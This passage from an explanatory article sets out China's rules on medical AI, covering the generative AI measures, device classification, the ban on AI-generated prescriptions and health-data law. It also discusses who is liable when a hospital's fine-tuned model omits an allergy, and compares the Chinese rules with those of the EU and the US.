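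Official policy favours rapid adoption: according to China Daily, national guidelines from November 2025 call for widespread use of AI in primary care, specialist decisions and patient services by 2027, and for almost every small local clinic to have AI assistance by 2030. Local clinics have the most to gain because they have few specialists, but they also have the fewest people who could run a validation study or catch a model's mistake.

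### The rules in China

China has no single law on medical AI, so a developer's duties depend on who uses the model and what it does.

The *generative AI measures*, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services for the public. Providers must state whom a service is for and what it is meant to do, take steps to make its answers accurate and reliable, and handle complaints. The measures set no maximum error rate for medical answers. They cover Afu but exempt organisations that use a model only internally, so they don't apply to Yiwen while only staff use it. They would apply if the hospital put the same model in an app for patients.

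*Medical-device rules* generally cover software that analyses scans but not software that works only with text. The drug regulator's 2021 guidance puts a scan-reading program in Class III, the strictest category, if its method is not yet well proven and it helps with decisions such as judging whether a lesion is malignant. Drafting notes with Yiwen would therefore need no device approval, but pointing out lesions on scans probably would. Afu's video calls are harder to classify, because a phone isn't a medical device but the guidance can cover data from ordinary equipment in special cases.

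Approval also limits later changes. Under the regulator's 2022 guidance on reviewing AI devices, an update is major if it changes the algorithm, or if it uses new training data that significantly change the measured performance. Major updates need a new review, so a hospital can't fine-tune an approved device every month and keep relying on the original approval.

The 2022 rules for online medical care strictly forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription, and AI software must not take the doctor's place. These rules cover online care, but in ordinary clinics, too, only qualified and registered doctors may prescribe. A model like Lingdan-V2, which was trained to choose herbs, may therefore make suggestions to a practitioner but may not issue a prescription to a patient. The rules don't make clear how much a doctor must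 do beyond approving the model's suggestion.

*Health-data law* applies even if the records never leave the building. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a hospital must assess the risks before it processes health information and keep the assessment for at least three years. If it hires a company to fine-tune the model, it must agree with the company on the purpose and methods and supervise the work. Separate rules from 2018 require organisations to store health data on servers in China. Running an open model on site makes these duties easier to meet.

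On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement alone creates no new duties for hospitals, but if the standards require monitoring after launch, they could fill the largest gap in the present rules, which contain little about text models once they are in use.

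### Who is responsible for an altered model

Suppose a hospital downloads LingSante, fine-tunes it on its own records and uses it to draft notes. A draft omits a penicillin allergy, a doctor signs it, and the patient has a severe reaction to an injection.

Under China's Civil Code, a hospital pays compensation if it or its staff were at fault. The patient would have a strong case here, because the doctor signed a record without checking something basic. Blaming the model would be a poor defence if the hospital had told its staff to review every draft. The hospital's case would be even weaker if it had fine-tuned the model and never retested it.

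The patient could also try to claim against Ant. Ant disclaims liability in the licence, but the patient never agreed to it, so it mainly restricts what the hospital can claim. The patient would have to connect the harm to something Ant did wrong, and Ant could answer that it had called for qualified review in the model card and that the hospital had changed the weights. To show that the fault was in the original weights, the hospital would need to have kept a copy of them, along with its test results from before and after fine-tuning. Without these, it may be impossible to tell whose training caused the omission.

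If the model were an approved medical device, the patient could claim for a defect from either the hospital or the manufacturer, and a hospital that paid for a defect it hadn't caused could recover the money from the manufacturer. It is unsettled whether a court would treat a text model outside the device rules as a product. An executive at Hygon, the chip company that helped build Yiwen, told 卢 that unclear responsibility for AI-assisted decisions was one reason medical AI had spread more slowly than expected.

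The European Union classifies software by its intended purpose. Software meant to help with diagnosis or treatment is a medical device even if it reads only text, and most such software needs an outside assessment. Lighter rules apply to a device that a hospital builds for its own patients, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, although these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. New EU liability rules, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software and treat whoever substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A European hospital that fine-tuned LingSante and supplied it to others could hardly argue that it was only a user.

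In the United States, regulation depends more on whom the software advises. Software that advises health professionals can be exempt from the device rules if it doesn't analyse images and lets them check the basis for each recommendation. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for this exemption. A text chatbot that tells a patient with chest pain to rest at home could therefore be a regulated device in both the EU and the United States. In China it generally wouldn't be, and the generative AI measures would cover it instead.
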